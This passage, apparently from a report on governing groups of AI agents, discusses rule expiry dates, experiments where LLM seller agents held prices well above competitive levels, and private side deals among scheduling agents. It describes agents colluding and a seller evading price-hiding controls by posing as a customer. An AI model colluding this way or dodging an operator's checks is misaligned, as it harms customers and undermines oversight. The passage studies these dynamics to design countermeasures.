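Expiry dates for agents' rules are still only a proposal. None of the experiments discussed here used them, and the laws in Rehm's fishery ran every round with no end date. Researchers could easily add an expiry date to a law written as a program and count how often agents renewed rules that benefited only a few of them.

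### Limits on private channels

Researchers have tested limits on communication more than open entry or expiry dates. Closing private channels isn't enough if sellers can still see each other's public prices, but hiding some of that public information can help. When Keppo and colleagues stopped one of two DeepSeek sellers from seeing its rival's past prices, prices fell from 22% above the competitive level to 7% above it. The same change had a proportionally smaller effect on GPT-5-mini, whose prices fell from 57% above to 42% above.

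Hiding prices from everyone, though, would make it harder for customers to find a good deal. It might be possible to show customers current prices while delaying the full price history that sellers use to detect cheating. But a seller could get around this by posing as a customer and keeping its own records.

Private messages are also useful for ordinary coordination. In one round of the shared-computer experiment that Kumar and colleagues reproduce, three agents had bid 250, 220 and 150 credits for the first slot. They agreed privately to submit identical ballots that put the highest bidder first, which settled the queue in one vote and left no idle time on the machine. But the lowest bidder asked for a favour in return, and the highest bidder promised one. Banning private messages would have prevented that promise, but might also have slowed the scheduling. If the operator published the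 messages after each vote, the agents could still coordinate quickly, and everyone else would know who owed whom a favour.
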